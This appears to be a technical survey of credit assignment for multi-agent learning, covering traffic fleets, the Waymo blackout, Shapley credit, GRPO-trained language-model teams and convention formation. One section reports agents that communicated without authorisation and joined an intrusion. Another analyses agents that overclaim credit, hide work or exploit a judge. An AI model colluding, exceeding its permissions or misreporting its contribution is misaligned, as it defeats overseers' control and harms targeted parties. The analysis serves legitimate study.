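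These observations fit the intended effect, but Lee and colleagues conclude only that the cars may have helped. They did not expect so few cars to remove the waves, and the maps show that the waves remained. Traffic could also have differed between the two days, and nobody randomized whether the controllers were on. Drivers may be more likely to take over in a bad jam, in which case the jam would have caused the controllers to be inactive, rather than the inactive controllers causing the jam. The *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles* project page reports that traffic density fell by 8% during the trial, but density also falls when fewer people drive.

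*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* provides more direct evidence for a one-copy effect. It reports that during the same trial a single car, in one of four lanes, reduced the swings in speed and the differences in speed between vehicles. This car used a hand-designed feedback rule, so the result shows that one car can influence motorway traffic, but it does not show how well the learned policy did so.

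The researchers could have estimated the policy effect by switching the whole fleet on and off at random times and comparing the periods, with a pause between them for old waves to clear. Five mornings would have provided few comparisons. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) notes that the team also tested several kinds of controller that week, which would have left even fewer comparisons for each policy.

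*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) later used the cameras' data to trace more than 500,000 virtual vehicles through waves recorded on the same road. Such data can show how much smoothing could reduce emissions, but not how much of that reduction a particular fleet achieved. More broadly, *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025) notes that engineers design and analyse most automated driving strategies for individual vehicles, and that the combined effect on traffic is still not understood.

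### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that Waymo's driverless cars froze mid-ride across the city. Videos showed several standing in the road with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also request confirmation that it has made the safest choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the blackout, but the requests came in a spike and formed a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on already congested streets, which made the congestion worse.

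Asking for a check is a sensible rule for one car, because a short wait does little harm and a mistake at a junction could injure someone. Waymo introduced the checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The rule causes problems only when many cars need the same service at the same time.

This can happen quickly. In an invented example, 20 people answer requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, 600 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. One car that doesn't ask shortens the wait by only 1.5 seconds for each car behind it. If every copy asked a third less often, 40 requests would arrive each minute and no backlog would form. A trial with a tenth of the fleet would produce only six requests a minute, so it would not reveal the problem.

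A backlog can also make itself worse. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the cars' software and the remote staff treat each vehicle as independent.

The backlog may not have been the only cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out cellular networks, and linked the incident to the danger of robotaxis losing contact with remote staff. Waymo's account does not mention lost connections. A car without a signal would be stuck even if no other car were asking for help, so more staff or fewer requests would not help it. Waymo also did not say how many requests there were or how long cars waited, so it is hard to judge how much each cause contributed.

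During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. This reduced the number of active copies without changing the policy. Afterwards, it began updating the whole fleet so that each car receives information about regional power cuts and can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it was revising the confirmation checks to suit the fleet's current size. The added information lets one policy behave differently in two situations that look the same from a single junction. A car can still request a check at an isolated broken light, when help is readily available, and request fewer during a blackout. However, this means that cars receive fewer checks when the streets are unusually chaotic.

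### A threshold that hides the policy effect

A simplified version of the blackout shows why ordinary training might not find such a change. A hundred copies each ask for help with probability p, independently of one another. If at most 60 ask, the service answers them all. If more than 60 ask, it breaks down and answers nobody. (This is harsher than Waymo's backlog, where answers came late. But an answer that arrives after a car has blocked the road may be worth little.)

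A particular copy receives an answer if it asks, which has probability p, and if at most 59 of the other 99 copies ask. The average number of answered requests is therefore

F(p) = 100p · P(at most 59 of the other 99 ask)

The probability comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in 99 tosses of a coin with bias p.

| p | Average number of requests | Chance of overload | Average number answered |
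|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40 | below 0.01% | 40.0 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 1.8% | 48.9 |
| 0.515 | 51.5 | 3.6% | 49.3 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 46% | 30.3 |
| 0.70 | 70 | 98% | 1.2 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 100% | 0 |

The best shared policy has p of about 0.515. This keeps the average number of requests well below the limit of 60, a margin needed because the number typically varies by about 5 between rounds and exceeding the limit loses every answer.

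Now suppose training starts at p = 1. If one copy stops asking, 99 requests remain and the service still answers nobody, so the one-copy effect is zero. Every copy's difference reward is also zero, as it was for the drivers on the jammed road in the mean-field example. At least 40 copies have to stop asking before anything improves, and for p close to 1 the chance of that is roughly proportional to (1 − p)⁴⁰. This function is extremely flat at p = 1, where its first 39 derivatives are all zero.

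The full gradient of the shared policy is therefore zero, even with all the cross-effect terms included. But changing the policy from p = 1 to p = 0.515 raises the average number of answers by 49.3. The cross-effect terms describe the effect of changing the policy only when the change is very small, and no very small change helps here.

If the copies could be told apart, for example by numbered tags, copies 1 to 60 could always ask and the others never, which would yield 60 answers every time. Copies that must behave identically receive about 10.7 fewer. As with the coin-tossing copies that split over two roads, the relative loss is smaller in a larger population. With 10,000 copies and a limit of 6,000, the best shared policy yields about 5,850 answers, more than 97% of the maximum, compared with 82% for 100 copies.

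### Dividing the harm: the Shapley value

When all 100 copies ask, the service fails, although no copy made a difference by itself. An investigator who added up the one-copy effects would conclude that no copy contributed to the failure. The Shapley value, from 1950s game theory, avoids this by averaging a copy's effect over every group it could have joined.

Imagine that the copies that asked join one at a time in a random order, and charge each copy for the change in harm when it joins. Its Shapley value is its average charge over all possible orders. Let h(S) be the harm if only the copies in the set S ask, and let N be the number of copies. Then

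φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [h(S with i) − h(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain copy i, and |S| is the number of copies in S. The factorial factor is the probability that exactly the copies in S come before i.

Score the overload as one unit of harm, so that h is 1 if more than 60 copies ask and 0 otherwise. The first 60 copies to join cause no harm, the 61st causes all of it, and the rest add nothing. Copy i is therefore charged only if exactly 60 others come before it. The number of ways to choose those 60 from the other 99 is 99!/(60! 39!), which gives

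φᵢ = [99!/(60! 39!)] · [60! 39!/100!] = 1/100

Each copy's marginal share, the change when it leaves the full group, is 0. Its Shapley share is 1/100, and the hundred shares add up to the whole harm. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the Shapley value's standard properties, along with the rules that players with identical contributions receive equal shares and that a player who never changes the result receives nothing. If only 70 copies had asked, each of them would have a share of 1/70, and the other 30 would have a share of 0.

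This is useful for dividing a bill. If one company owns 50 of the 70 cars that sent requests and another owns 20, their shares are 5/7 and 2/7. But the shares depend on what we count as a player. If the players are the two companies, each pays half, since neither could have overloaded the service alone. If the policy is the only player, it is responsible for all the harm, which is correct but doesn't help anyone improve the policy.

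The trainer also cannot work out from equal shares how far to change the policy. The total charge is one unit whether 61 copies ask or 100, although the first case needs one fewer request and the second needs 40 fewer. Using the charge as a reward does discourage asking wherever p is below 1, even where the true gradient is almost zero. But the charge leaves out the benefit of answered requests, so training on it alone would keep pushing p towards zero.

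Suppose we include the benefit by dividing up the number of answered requests instead. If K copies ask, each of them receives 1 when K is at most 60 and 0 when K is larger, so a copy's Shapley share is 1 if its own request was answered and 0 otherwise. Training on this share leaves out the cross-effect terms, as training on averaged revenue does in Lin and colleagues' ride-hailing fleet. Asking never earns a copy less than staying silent, so p rises to 1 and the service fails, even though the division is fair.

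### Estimating Shapley credit

The formula also takes a lot of computation. With 100 copies, it has 2⁹⁹ terms for each copy. If the copies are interchangeable, only the number of copies in a set matters, so 101 values of h are enough. When copies are in different situations, the usual approach is to sample some of the sets.

Li, Kuang and colleagues do this with a critic that predicts the team's return. They replace the actions of a sampled set of agents with a default action and compare the predictions with and without a particular agent in the set. With sampling, the computation grows polynomially rather than factorially with the number of agents. They report better results than earlier methods on StarCraft II battles, especially the harder ones. The credit still depends on a critic's predictions for combinations of actions that did not occur, and Moghaddasi's wildfire critics predicted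 such combinations wrongly.

A threshold also makes sampling inefficient. In the example, a given copy is 61st in only one in a hundred random orders, so estimating its share to within about 10% takes nearly 10,000 orders.

The more recent *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) reduces the computation needed for the related problem of dividing the return among one agent's successive actions. The method replaces a random selection of the actions and simulates what would have happened. It reuses the real events for as long as the simulated history matches the real one, which removes unnecessary noise. One simulation gives estimates for all T actions in time proportional to T. Li, Lee and Bareinboim prove that rewarding the agent with these values leaves its optimal policy unchanged.

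That guarantee holds for a single agent that collects all the credit over time, but not for copies that each learn from their own share, as the example with answered requests shows. Estimating the shares with less computation would therefore help explain a failure, but using the shares as rewards would still cause the same problem.

### Getting training past the threshold

One remedy is to make the penalty gradual. We could score K requests as

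R(K) = min(K, 60) − c · max(0, K − 60)

so that each request beyond the limit costs c instead of the first one wiping out everything. At K = 100, every copy that stops asking now raises the score by c, and the gradient points the right way. FACET's congestion penalty had a similar form.

The choice of c matters. One more request adds 1 to the score if at most 59 other copies ask, and subtracts c if more do. The best p for the gradual score therefore satisfies

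P(at most 59 of the other 99 ask) = c/(1 + c)

With c = 1, this gives p ≈ 0.60, where the real service answers only about 30 requests on average. With c = 20, it gives p ≈ 0.517 and an average of about 49.3 answered requests, which is almost the best possible. A mild penalty is enough to move training away from p = 1, but the resulting policy may still be far from the best one, so the designer has to check it against the real threshold.

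Another remedy is to explore changes to the whole policy. Suppose each copy occasionally stays silent at random, so that p = 0.8. The number of copies that ask will be 60 or fewer in only about one round in 280,000, so the service will almost never work during training. If the trainer draws one value of p at random between 0 and 1 for each round and gives it to every copy, every number of requests from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and about 59% of rounds produce at least one answer. This search is easy with one parameter but harder with the many parameters of a neural network, because each round yields a single score for a change to all of them. It should also be done in a simulator, because few operators would let a whole fleet try random policies on a city's streets.

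The simulator also needs the right number of copies. A policy trained with 20 copies and a limit of 60 learns that asking always works, and it fails completely when a hundred copies use it. If simulating a hundred takes too much computation, the designer can reduce the limit in proportion. With 20 copies and a limit of 12, the best p is about 0.47, which would yield about 47 answers in the full fleet. This policy is slightly too cautious, because random variation is proportionally larger in a small population, but it loses only about two answers.

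Since fleets grow, testing at one size is not enough. In fleets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 copies, the policy that always asks receives 20, 40, 60 and 0 answers, so a test that stopped at 60 copies would miss the failure at 80. The arrangement of the copies can matter too. In traffic simulations, *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) varies both the share of automated cars and how closely they cluster.

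A policy trained across many fleet sizes also needs some way to recognise the size of its current fleet. If it observes only its own junction, it must use the same p in a fleet of 50, where it could always ask, and in a fleet of 100, where it should ask about half the time. Information about the load removes this conflict if the copies ask one after another and each can see the current count of requests the service has accepted. The first 60 can then ask and the rest can hold back, which achieves all 60 answers with one shared policy and no tags. If many copies act at once on the same outdated count, they can still exceed the limit.

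## Teams of language models: dividing one reward among copies of a model

A hard research question often splits into independent searches, so one copy of a language model can hand parts of the job to others. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a single network fills every role. The planner divides the question into briefs, each worker searches the web for one brief and returns a short report, and the critic checks the reports and the final answer for missing evidence. The copies differ only in their instructions and the text they have read, so the role is part of the input, like the tags that let identical taxis behave differently.

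A rollout is everything the team does on one question, from the first brief to the final answer. Training gives the whole rollout one reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As with other copies of a shared policy, the gradient is a sum with one term per copy. (The web pages the copies read are context, so training does not reinforce them.) The remaining choice is the number that multiplies each copy's term.

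### Scoring an attempt against its group

Many of these systems use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, or a close variant. The model makes n separate attempts at the same question, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, give the advantage of attempt i as

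Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the mean of the n rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each success receives 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing.

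The group's average does the work of a baseline, which saves training a critic to predict the return. It includes the attempt's own reward, but this does little harm, because

rᵢ − r̄ = ((n − 1)/n) · (rᵢ − average of the other rewards)

With eight attempts, the advantage is one-eighth smaller than it would be if the baseline were the average reward of the other seven. That average is a valid baseline as long as attempt i cannot affect the other attempts.

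For a team, one attempt is usually a complete rollout. Wu and colleagues run the whole team four times on each question and compare the four results.

### The same reward for every role

The simplest division gives every copy the advantage of its rollout. Like any global reward, this keeps the cross-effect terms but adds noise. For example, if one sub-agent reports something false but the main agent ignores it and answers correctly, training makes the false report more probable along with the rest of the rollout.

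Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys methods for such teams and describes three ways in which uniform credit fails. One is that it works poorly on long runs. The Chinese company Moonshot reported runs of up to 1,500 coordinated steps, and a single reward at the end gives very little information about any one step. Zhang gives no exact rate for this loss of information, but invented numbers can illustrate it. If a decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, a trainer needs about 5,000 rollouts with the decision and 5,000 without it before the expected difference is two standard errors above zero.

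Contributions can also be very unequal. A message pointing out that a plan cannot work may keep the whole run from failing, yet it receives the same advantage as a routine progress note. Only one of the 84 works in Zhang's survey estimates what would have happened without a particular message.

The third failure concerns the decision to create a sub-agent at all. Suppose the main agent delegates a search and the team succeeds. The record does not show whether the team would have succeeded without delegating. Comparing runs that delegated with runs that did not does not settle this either, because the main agent may delegate mostly on hard questions. Zhang points out that a fair comparison requires trying both choices from the same starting point.

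A developer can make that comparison by saving the text up to the decision and continuing it both ways, but the computation needed rises steeply with the length of the run. Replaying the rest of a 1,500-step run once from every step adds an average of about 750 steps per decision, or about 1.1 million in total.

### Training only the coordinator

Moonshot avoided the problem by not training the sub-agents. Its report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that creates sub-agents and assigns them tasks. During training, the sub-agents' parameters are frozen and their text does not enter the objective. Moonshot's stated reasons are "credit assignment ambiguity" and unstable training. According to the Prompt Engineering Guide, the frozen sub-agents are earlier checkpoints of the same policy, and the orchestrator's training treats their work as part of the environment. So the orchestrator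 can learn to plan around a sub-agent's false reports, perhaps by asking two sub-agents the same thing, but training does not make such reports rarer.

The orchestrator's own decisions still need credit. Kimi's announcement calls the feedback from the sub-agents delayed and sparse, and warns of a collapse in which the orchestrator stops working in parallel. Moonshot therefore added two terms to the reward, which Zhang gives as

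r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

The first term scores the result, the second rewards running sub-agents in parallel, and the third rewards sub-agents that finish their tasks. Without the third term, an orchestrator could earn the second reward by starting sub-agents that do nothing useful. Moonshot reduces the weights on the second and third terms to zero during training, so by the end only the result counts.

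Wu and colleagues object that freezing the sub-agents can leave the orchestrator mismatched with them. All the roles share one set of parameters, so an update based on the orchestrator's text also changes how the network behaves as a sub-agent. If the developer then runs the new network in both roles, the orchestrator works with sub-agents it never trained with, and no term in the gradient measured how good they are.

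They compared the alternatives on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. All the versions started from the same model, which had already been trained on examples of delegation. The last column shows the number of tool calls per question, counting only the longest branch when sub-agents work in parallel.

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps |
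|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.50% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
| Main agent only, sub-agents frozen | 70.39% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| Both roles, same reward | 71.00% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| Both roles, credit filtered by a judge | 73.49% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Neither freezing nor a uniform reward improved on the starting model's accuracy. But BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and chance could explain much of the differences between rows. The difference in steps is much larger. The method in the last row needed 24.5% fewer steps than the version with a uniform reward, although its reward did not include the number of steps.

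In that method, a separate judge model reads each sub-agent's report, the search results behind it and the correct answer, and labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful. Helpful reports receive the team's advantage only if it is positive, and harmful reports only if it is negative. Neutral reports and the main agent always receive it. A label counts as neutral if the judge's confidence in it is below 80%.

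The filter in effect rewards the label itself, although Wu and colleagues describe it as filtering credit, with the correct answer still the only reward. Suppose two of four rollouts succeed, giving advantages of +1 and −1. A report labeled helpful receives +1 in a successful rollout and 0 in a failed one, while a report labeled harmful receives 0 and −1. If each label is equally common in both kinds of rollout, helpful reports average +0.5 and harmful ones −0.5. Sub-agents therefore learn to write whatever the judge labels helpful, even on questions where the label has no connection with success. This is useful while the judge is right, because it teaches sub-agents to be accurate even when the main agent wastes their work, but it also rewards them for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

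### Removing one contribution

Difference rewards suggest a more direct measurement, which is to take out one role's contribution and see what the team does without it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, tried this on mathematics problems with two agents, each with its own parameters. A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the problem without the Thinker's text, and credits the Thinker with

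Δ = R_joint − R_solo

Δ is zero if the Solver is right with or without the Thinker's text, and negative if the text turns a right answer into a wrong one. CCPO then rescales Δ and compares it with the other attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does. The Solver needs a different rule because without the Solver there is no answer to score. It receives a mixture of the joint and solo scores, which gives more weight to the joint score when the Thinker has recently been useful.

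The comparison included an untrained pair and a pair trained on a shared reward. The table shows the percentage of problems each pair solved on two of the five test sets.

| Model | MATH500, untrained | MATH500, shared | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
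| Qwen3 4B | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO scored higher than the shared reward in 13 of the 18 comparisons across the test sets. On MATH500 it led with all four models, but by only 1.0 to 2.2 points, and a score on 500 problems varies by about 2 points by chance. The differences on AMC23 are larger, but some favor CCPO and others favor the shared reward, and that test has only 40 problems. With GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weighs each response as a whole, CCPO scored higher in four comparisons, lower in three and the same in three. Li and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not match the amount of computation, and they advise caution about small differences.

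Baba and colleagues found the opposite with chest X-rays. Three agents describe the left, right and central regions, and a fourth writes the report from their drafts. All four start from MedGemma 4B, a medical model, but each has its own trained parameters. The shared reward is the sum of three measures of agreement with the radiologist's report. In the removal-based version, the fourth agent writes the report again without one region's draft, and that region's agent receives the difference between the two scores. The fourth agent keeps the full reward.

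In the table, RadGraph F1 measures whether a report contains the right findings in the right places, CheXbert F1 measures whether it names the right conditions, and GREEN is a language model's grade for clinical accuracy. Higher scores are better.

| X-rays | Training | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Team, untrained | 0.106 | 0.309 | 0.344 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Single agent | 0.299 | 0.502 | 0.377 |
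| MIMIC-CXR | Team, removal-based reward | 0.292 | 0.518 | 0.369 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Team, shared reward | 0.316 | 0.556 | 0.398 |
| IU X-ray | Team, untrained | 0.141 | 0.348 | 0.649 |
| IU X-ray | Single agent | 0.358 | 0.495 | 0.629 |
| IU X-ray | Team, removal-based reward | 0.349 | 0.478 | 0.614 |
| IU X-ray | Team, shared reward | 0.365 | 0.516 | 0.659 |

The shared reward did better on every measure, and on IU X-ray the removal-based team did worse than a single trained agent. Baba and colleagues attribute this to the fourth agent never being without a draft in normal use. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects both the value of the missing draft and how well the agent handles an unfamiliar input. They conclude that a shared reward is enough for short, structured tasks like these.

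### Why removal adds noise

If the other regional agents did not read region k's draft, the score of the report without that draft does not depend on what agent k wrote. The score is therefore a baseline like COMA's, and it cancels from the average gradient even if the unfamiliar input makes the report strange. It can still add noise to the gradient estimate.

Suppose the two reports' scores each have variance v across attempts at the same X-ray, with correlation ρ. Their difference has variance 2(1 − ρ)v, which is smaller than v only if ρ is above 1/2. Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator kept the two versions closely matched by reusing the same random numbers. Two versions of a text are hard to keep matched this way, because a model given a different prompt soon writes different sentences, which change everything after them.

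For CCPO's Thinker, the correlation is zero because the solo answer is generated separately. It is related to the joint answer only through the problem, and GRPO's group average has already removed the effect of the problem's difficulty. If the pair solves a problem 60% of the time and the Solver alone solves it 50% of the time, subtracting the solo score raises the variance from 0.24 to 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. Averaging many solo answers would remove this extra noise, but the average would be the same for every attempt at the problem, so the group average would cancel it and leave the shared reward.

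On any one problem, CCPO pushes the Thinker in the same average direction as the shared reward does, but with more noise. Its rescaling also changes how much weight each problem gets. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score can reduce noise compared with subtracting nothing, but GRPO already subtracts a better baseline. CCPO's small gains may therefore come from the Solver's different reward, or from chance.

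Removal should be more useful in larger teams. If fifty sub-agents send drafts, the team can be scored with and without one draft while the other 49 stay the same, so most of the luck in those 49 cancels, as distant congestion did for the air traffic agents. Removal also tests how much a role contributes. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from their trained pairs, the score on MATH500 fell from 61.0 to 56.4 with the smallest model and from 77.6 to 76.0 with Qwen2.5 7B. The second pair gains little from its Thinker, so no division of credit can recover much from that role.

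### When helping the group lowers a copy's score

GRPO's average is a fair baseline only if the attempts don't affect each other. A developer might rank copies that do interact, such as eight copies working on separate tasks in one code base. None of the papers above derives what happens in that case, but it follows from GRPO's formula in a few lines.

Suppose an action by copy i changes its own reward by s and the reward of each of the other n − 1 copies by d. The group's average changes by (s + (n − 1)d)/n. Before the division by σ, copy i's advantage therefore changes by

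s − (s + (n − 1)d)/n = ((n − 1)/n) · (s − d)

If the action helps the others and leaves copy i's own reward unchanged, s is zero and copy i's advantage falls by d(n − 1)/n. With n = 8 and d = 0.2, it falls by 0.175, and the advantages of the other seven copies each rise by d/n = 0.025, for a total of 0.175. The action raises the group's total reward by 1.4, but the update makes the action less probable.

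Conversely, an action that lowers every other copy's reward by 0.2 raises the advantage of the copy that took it by 0.175. Training each copy on its own reward merely omits the cross-effect terms, but ranking interacting copies includes them with the wrong sign, each multiplied by −1/n. The policy therefore learns to help only when the helper gains more than each of the copies it helps. Dividing by σ can change these amounts, because σ also changes with the rewards, but it does not restore the missing credit.

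Wu and colleagues' system avoids the problem by comparing whole teams that don't interact with one another. When a sub-agent helps a teammate, it raises the reward of its own rollout but not those of the other three. If copies are scored individually, a developer could compute the baseline from separate runs of the same task.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone on a test coordinated with one another, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion at another company, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from multi-agent training, where agents have permission to delegate work and exchange messages.

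Individual scoring alone explains why agents read each other's notes better than it explains why they write them. An agent that uses another agent's notes does better on its own task, so individual scoring rewards reading them. Writing notes for others does not raise the writer's own score. If the reader is another attempt at the same task in the same GRPO group, the writer's advantage falls, by the formula above. (OpenAI's account does not say whether it used GRPO.)

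Some notes benefit the agent that writes them. OpenAI found that the communication often began when an agent left a note as its own external memory and other agents came across it. A request for help may also benefit the agent that makes it, if another agent answers. Answering is harder to explain, because it takes effort and improves only another agent's score. But under a team reward, a useful answer raises the reward of every agent on the team, including the one that gave it. Multi-agent training could therefore have taught the policy to help, and every copy would carry that habit into tasks it was supposed to do alone.

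The evidence is consistent with this account but does not prove it. OpenAI reports that serious unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run, which suggests that training reinforced it but does not show which episodes did so. Axios reported that some agents risked their own chance of success for the group. This looks like a habit from team training, but one of these agents had reasoned that its own chance was already close to zero, so by its own reasoning it had almost nothing to lose.

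Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission in another, apparently milder incident. Anderson wants to know whether Anthropic trains sub-agents in a similar way, and would be less worried if the behaviour were a by-product of such training than if it were a general strategy that models learn because it works. Training the same model again without the multi-agent episodes, and comparing how often its copies communicate, would directly measure how those episodes affected the policy. Removing one agent from the record of the incident would not measure this effect, because the other agents had the same tendency.

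OpenAI plans to address the problem with further multi-agent training, in environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Trust in such instructions may be a better target than communication itself, which the company still wants between agents working on the same task.

### Paying for contributions, and claims of credit

If a uniform reward is too noisy, an obvious next step is to reward each agent according to its contribution. Anderson warns that this gives agents a reason to look more useful than they are. They may free-ride on others' work, claim credit deceptively, or hide their own work so that others cannot take credit for it. In automated research, for instance, agents that can read one another's code changes might obscure their own. Anderson argues that adding another language model to catch such behaviour would not solve the problem, because as long as the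 behaviour earns a high reward, training favours subtler versions of it.

How real the danger is depends on how the trainer measures contributions. An exact difference reward leaves no room for false claims, since it rises only when the team's result does. Once agents take part in the scoring, there is room. Li and colleagues' second method, SEPO, has the Thinker and the Solver rate themselves and each other, and turns the ratings into shares of the credit. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. When the answer is right, a larger share adds up to 0.2 to an agent's reward, and when it is wrong, a larger share subtracts up to 0.2. If the team succeeds with probability P, claiming an extra share x changes the agent's expected reward by

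0.2x · P − 0.2x · (1 − P) = 0.2x · (2P − 1)

This is positive whenever P is above one half, whatever the agent contributed. If training reinforces the ratings along with the rest of the text, agents learn to claim credit when a right answer seems likely and to deny it when a wrong one does. The cap of 0.2 limits the damage, because every agent still gets a higher reward for a right answer than for a wrong one. In the tests, SEPO performed about as well as the shared reward. It scored 59.2% against 57.8% on MATH500 with one model, and both methods scored 87.0% with another.

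Measuring credit by removal can reward an agent for hiding information, even when no agent makes a claim. Suppose agent A finds a fact early in a project, and the trainer later measures A's contribution by deleting its final report. If A shared the fact, agent B can finish the job without the report, so A's credit is 0. If A kept the fact to itself, the team fails without the report, so A's credit is 1. The team's actual result is the same in both cases. The trainer deleted too little, because Wolpert and Tumer's theorem requires the subtracted term to replace everything that A's action affected, including B's knowledge of the fact. Replaying the project from before the discovery would give A the same credit whether it shared the fact or not, but that takes far more computation than deleting one report.

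The argument for rewarding agents by contribution is that shared rewards also have drawbacks. Zhang lists free-riding as a failure of shared rewards, because an agent that does nothing receives as much for a success as the agent that did the work. In Wu and colleagues' test, helpful reports became rarer after training on a uniform reward and more common with the judge's filter. Their judge also makes false claims harder to sustain, because it is not allowed to label a claim helpful without support. Anderson accepts that rewards based on contribution may improve performance.

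Parameter sharing reduces the risk of idleness under a shared reward, but not the risk of overclaiming under an individual bonus. When the agents are copies, no single copy can learn to be idle while the rest keep working. If the policy learns to be idle in some role, every copy in that role is idle and the team's reward falls. A shared reward therefore discourages idleness that hurts the result, although noise can slow the learning. An individual bonus rewards each copy for its claim, so the shared policy spreads overclaiming to all the copies even if the team's result does not improve.

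A developer who divides reward by contribution can watch for this during training by tracking the average credit that the judge or the agents assign and the team's score on new tasks. If credit keeps rising while the score stays flat, the policy is learning to earn credit instead of solving the task.

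## Conventions among language models: how group size changes the outcome

The research teams in the previous case had a correct answer to find. Copies of a model also have to make choices that have no correct answer, such as which of two date formats to use in a shared file. Either format works if everyone uses it, and a shared habit of this kind is called a convention. A reward for agreeing doesn't favour either format, so it can't explain why group after group of copies would all settle on the same one.

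*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) tests populations of language models with the naming game, the standard experiment on conventions. A program picks two copies at random and asks each to choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both copies gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each copy then learns what its partner chose and adds the result to a memory of its last five encounters. The program repeats this with other pairs until the words match in at least 98% of recent encounters.

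Each copy starts with an empty memory and a prompt to maximise its own points. The prompt describes a single partner but no population, so a copy's only information about the group comes from its last five encounters. No reward depends on the whole group agreeing.

The study covered four models: Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each population consisted of copies of a single model. The eleven word pairs came from a benchmark of social stereotypes and included man/woman, Black/White and straight/gay. Quadir, in a summary for City St George's, University of London, says the populations ranged from two agents to a million.

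Querying a language model for every choice in such a large population would take too much computation. But with two words and memories of up to five encounters, a memory can have only 1,365 different contents, counting the empty one. Flint and colleagues read off the model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory and stored the results in a table. A simulated copy looks up its memory and draws a word with the stored probability, so the table serves as the policy in this game. In a preprint with the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked this method against answers that Phi-4 generated in the usual way. With memories of three encounters, 4 of 64 probabilities differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance.

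### Amplified, induced and reversed preferences

Flint and colleagues compared the first word a copy chose, when its memory was empty, to the word the population eventually agreed on. The two differed in three ways.

Some groups amplified a preference. GPT and Llama copies initially favored "Mexican" over "American", and groups of 24 agreed on "Mexican" more often than a single copy chose it.

Other groups developed a preference that their members did not start with. GPT copies were neutral between "White" and "African" in their first choices, but larger populations of them favoured "African" more strongly.

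| GPT copies | Runs that agreed on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The third effect was a reversal. A single Llama copy preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay", so a test with five copies would not have shown the change.

The word a population settled on also depended on the model. Copies of all four models began with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his".

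For every model and word pair, larger populations were more predictable. Above some size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size was two copies for Llama with short/tall and about 10,000 for Qwen with Black/White. Large Llama populations never reached agreement with the pairs old/young or less/more.

### How a slight bias becomes a near certainty

An invented game simple enough to solve exactly can produce all three effects. Each copy remembers one word, A or B. When two copies meet, they keep their words if they match. If the words differ, the copy with B switches to A with probability 0.52, and the copy with A switches to B with probability 0.48.

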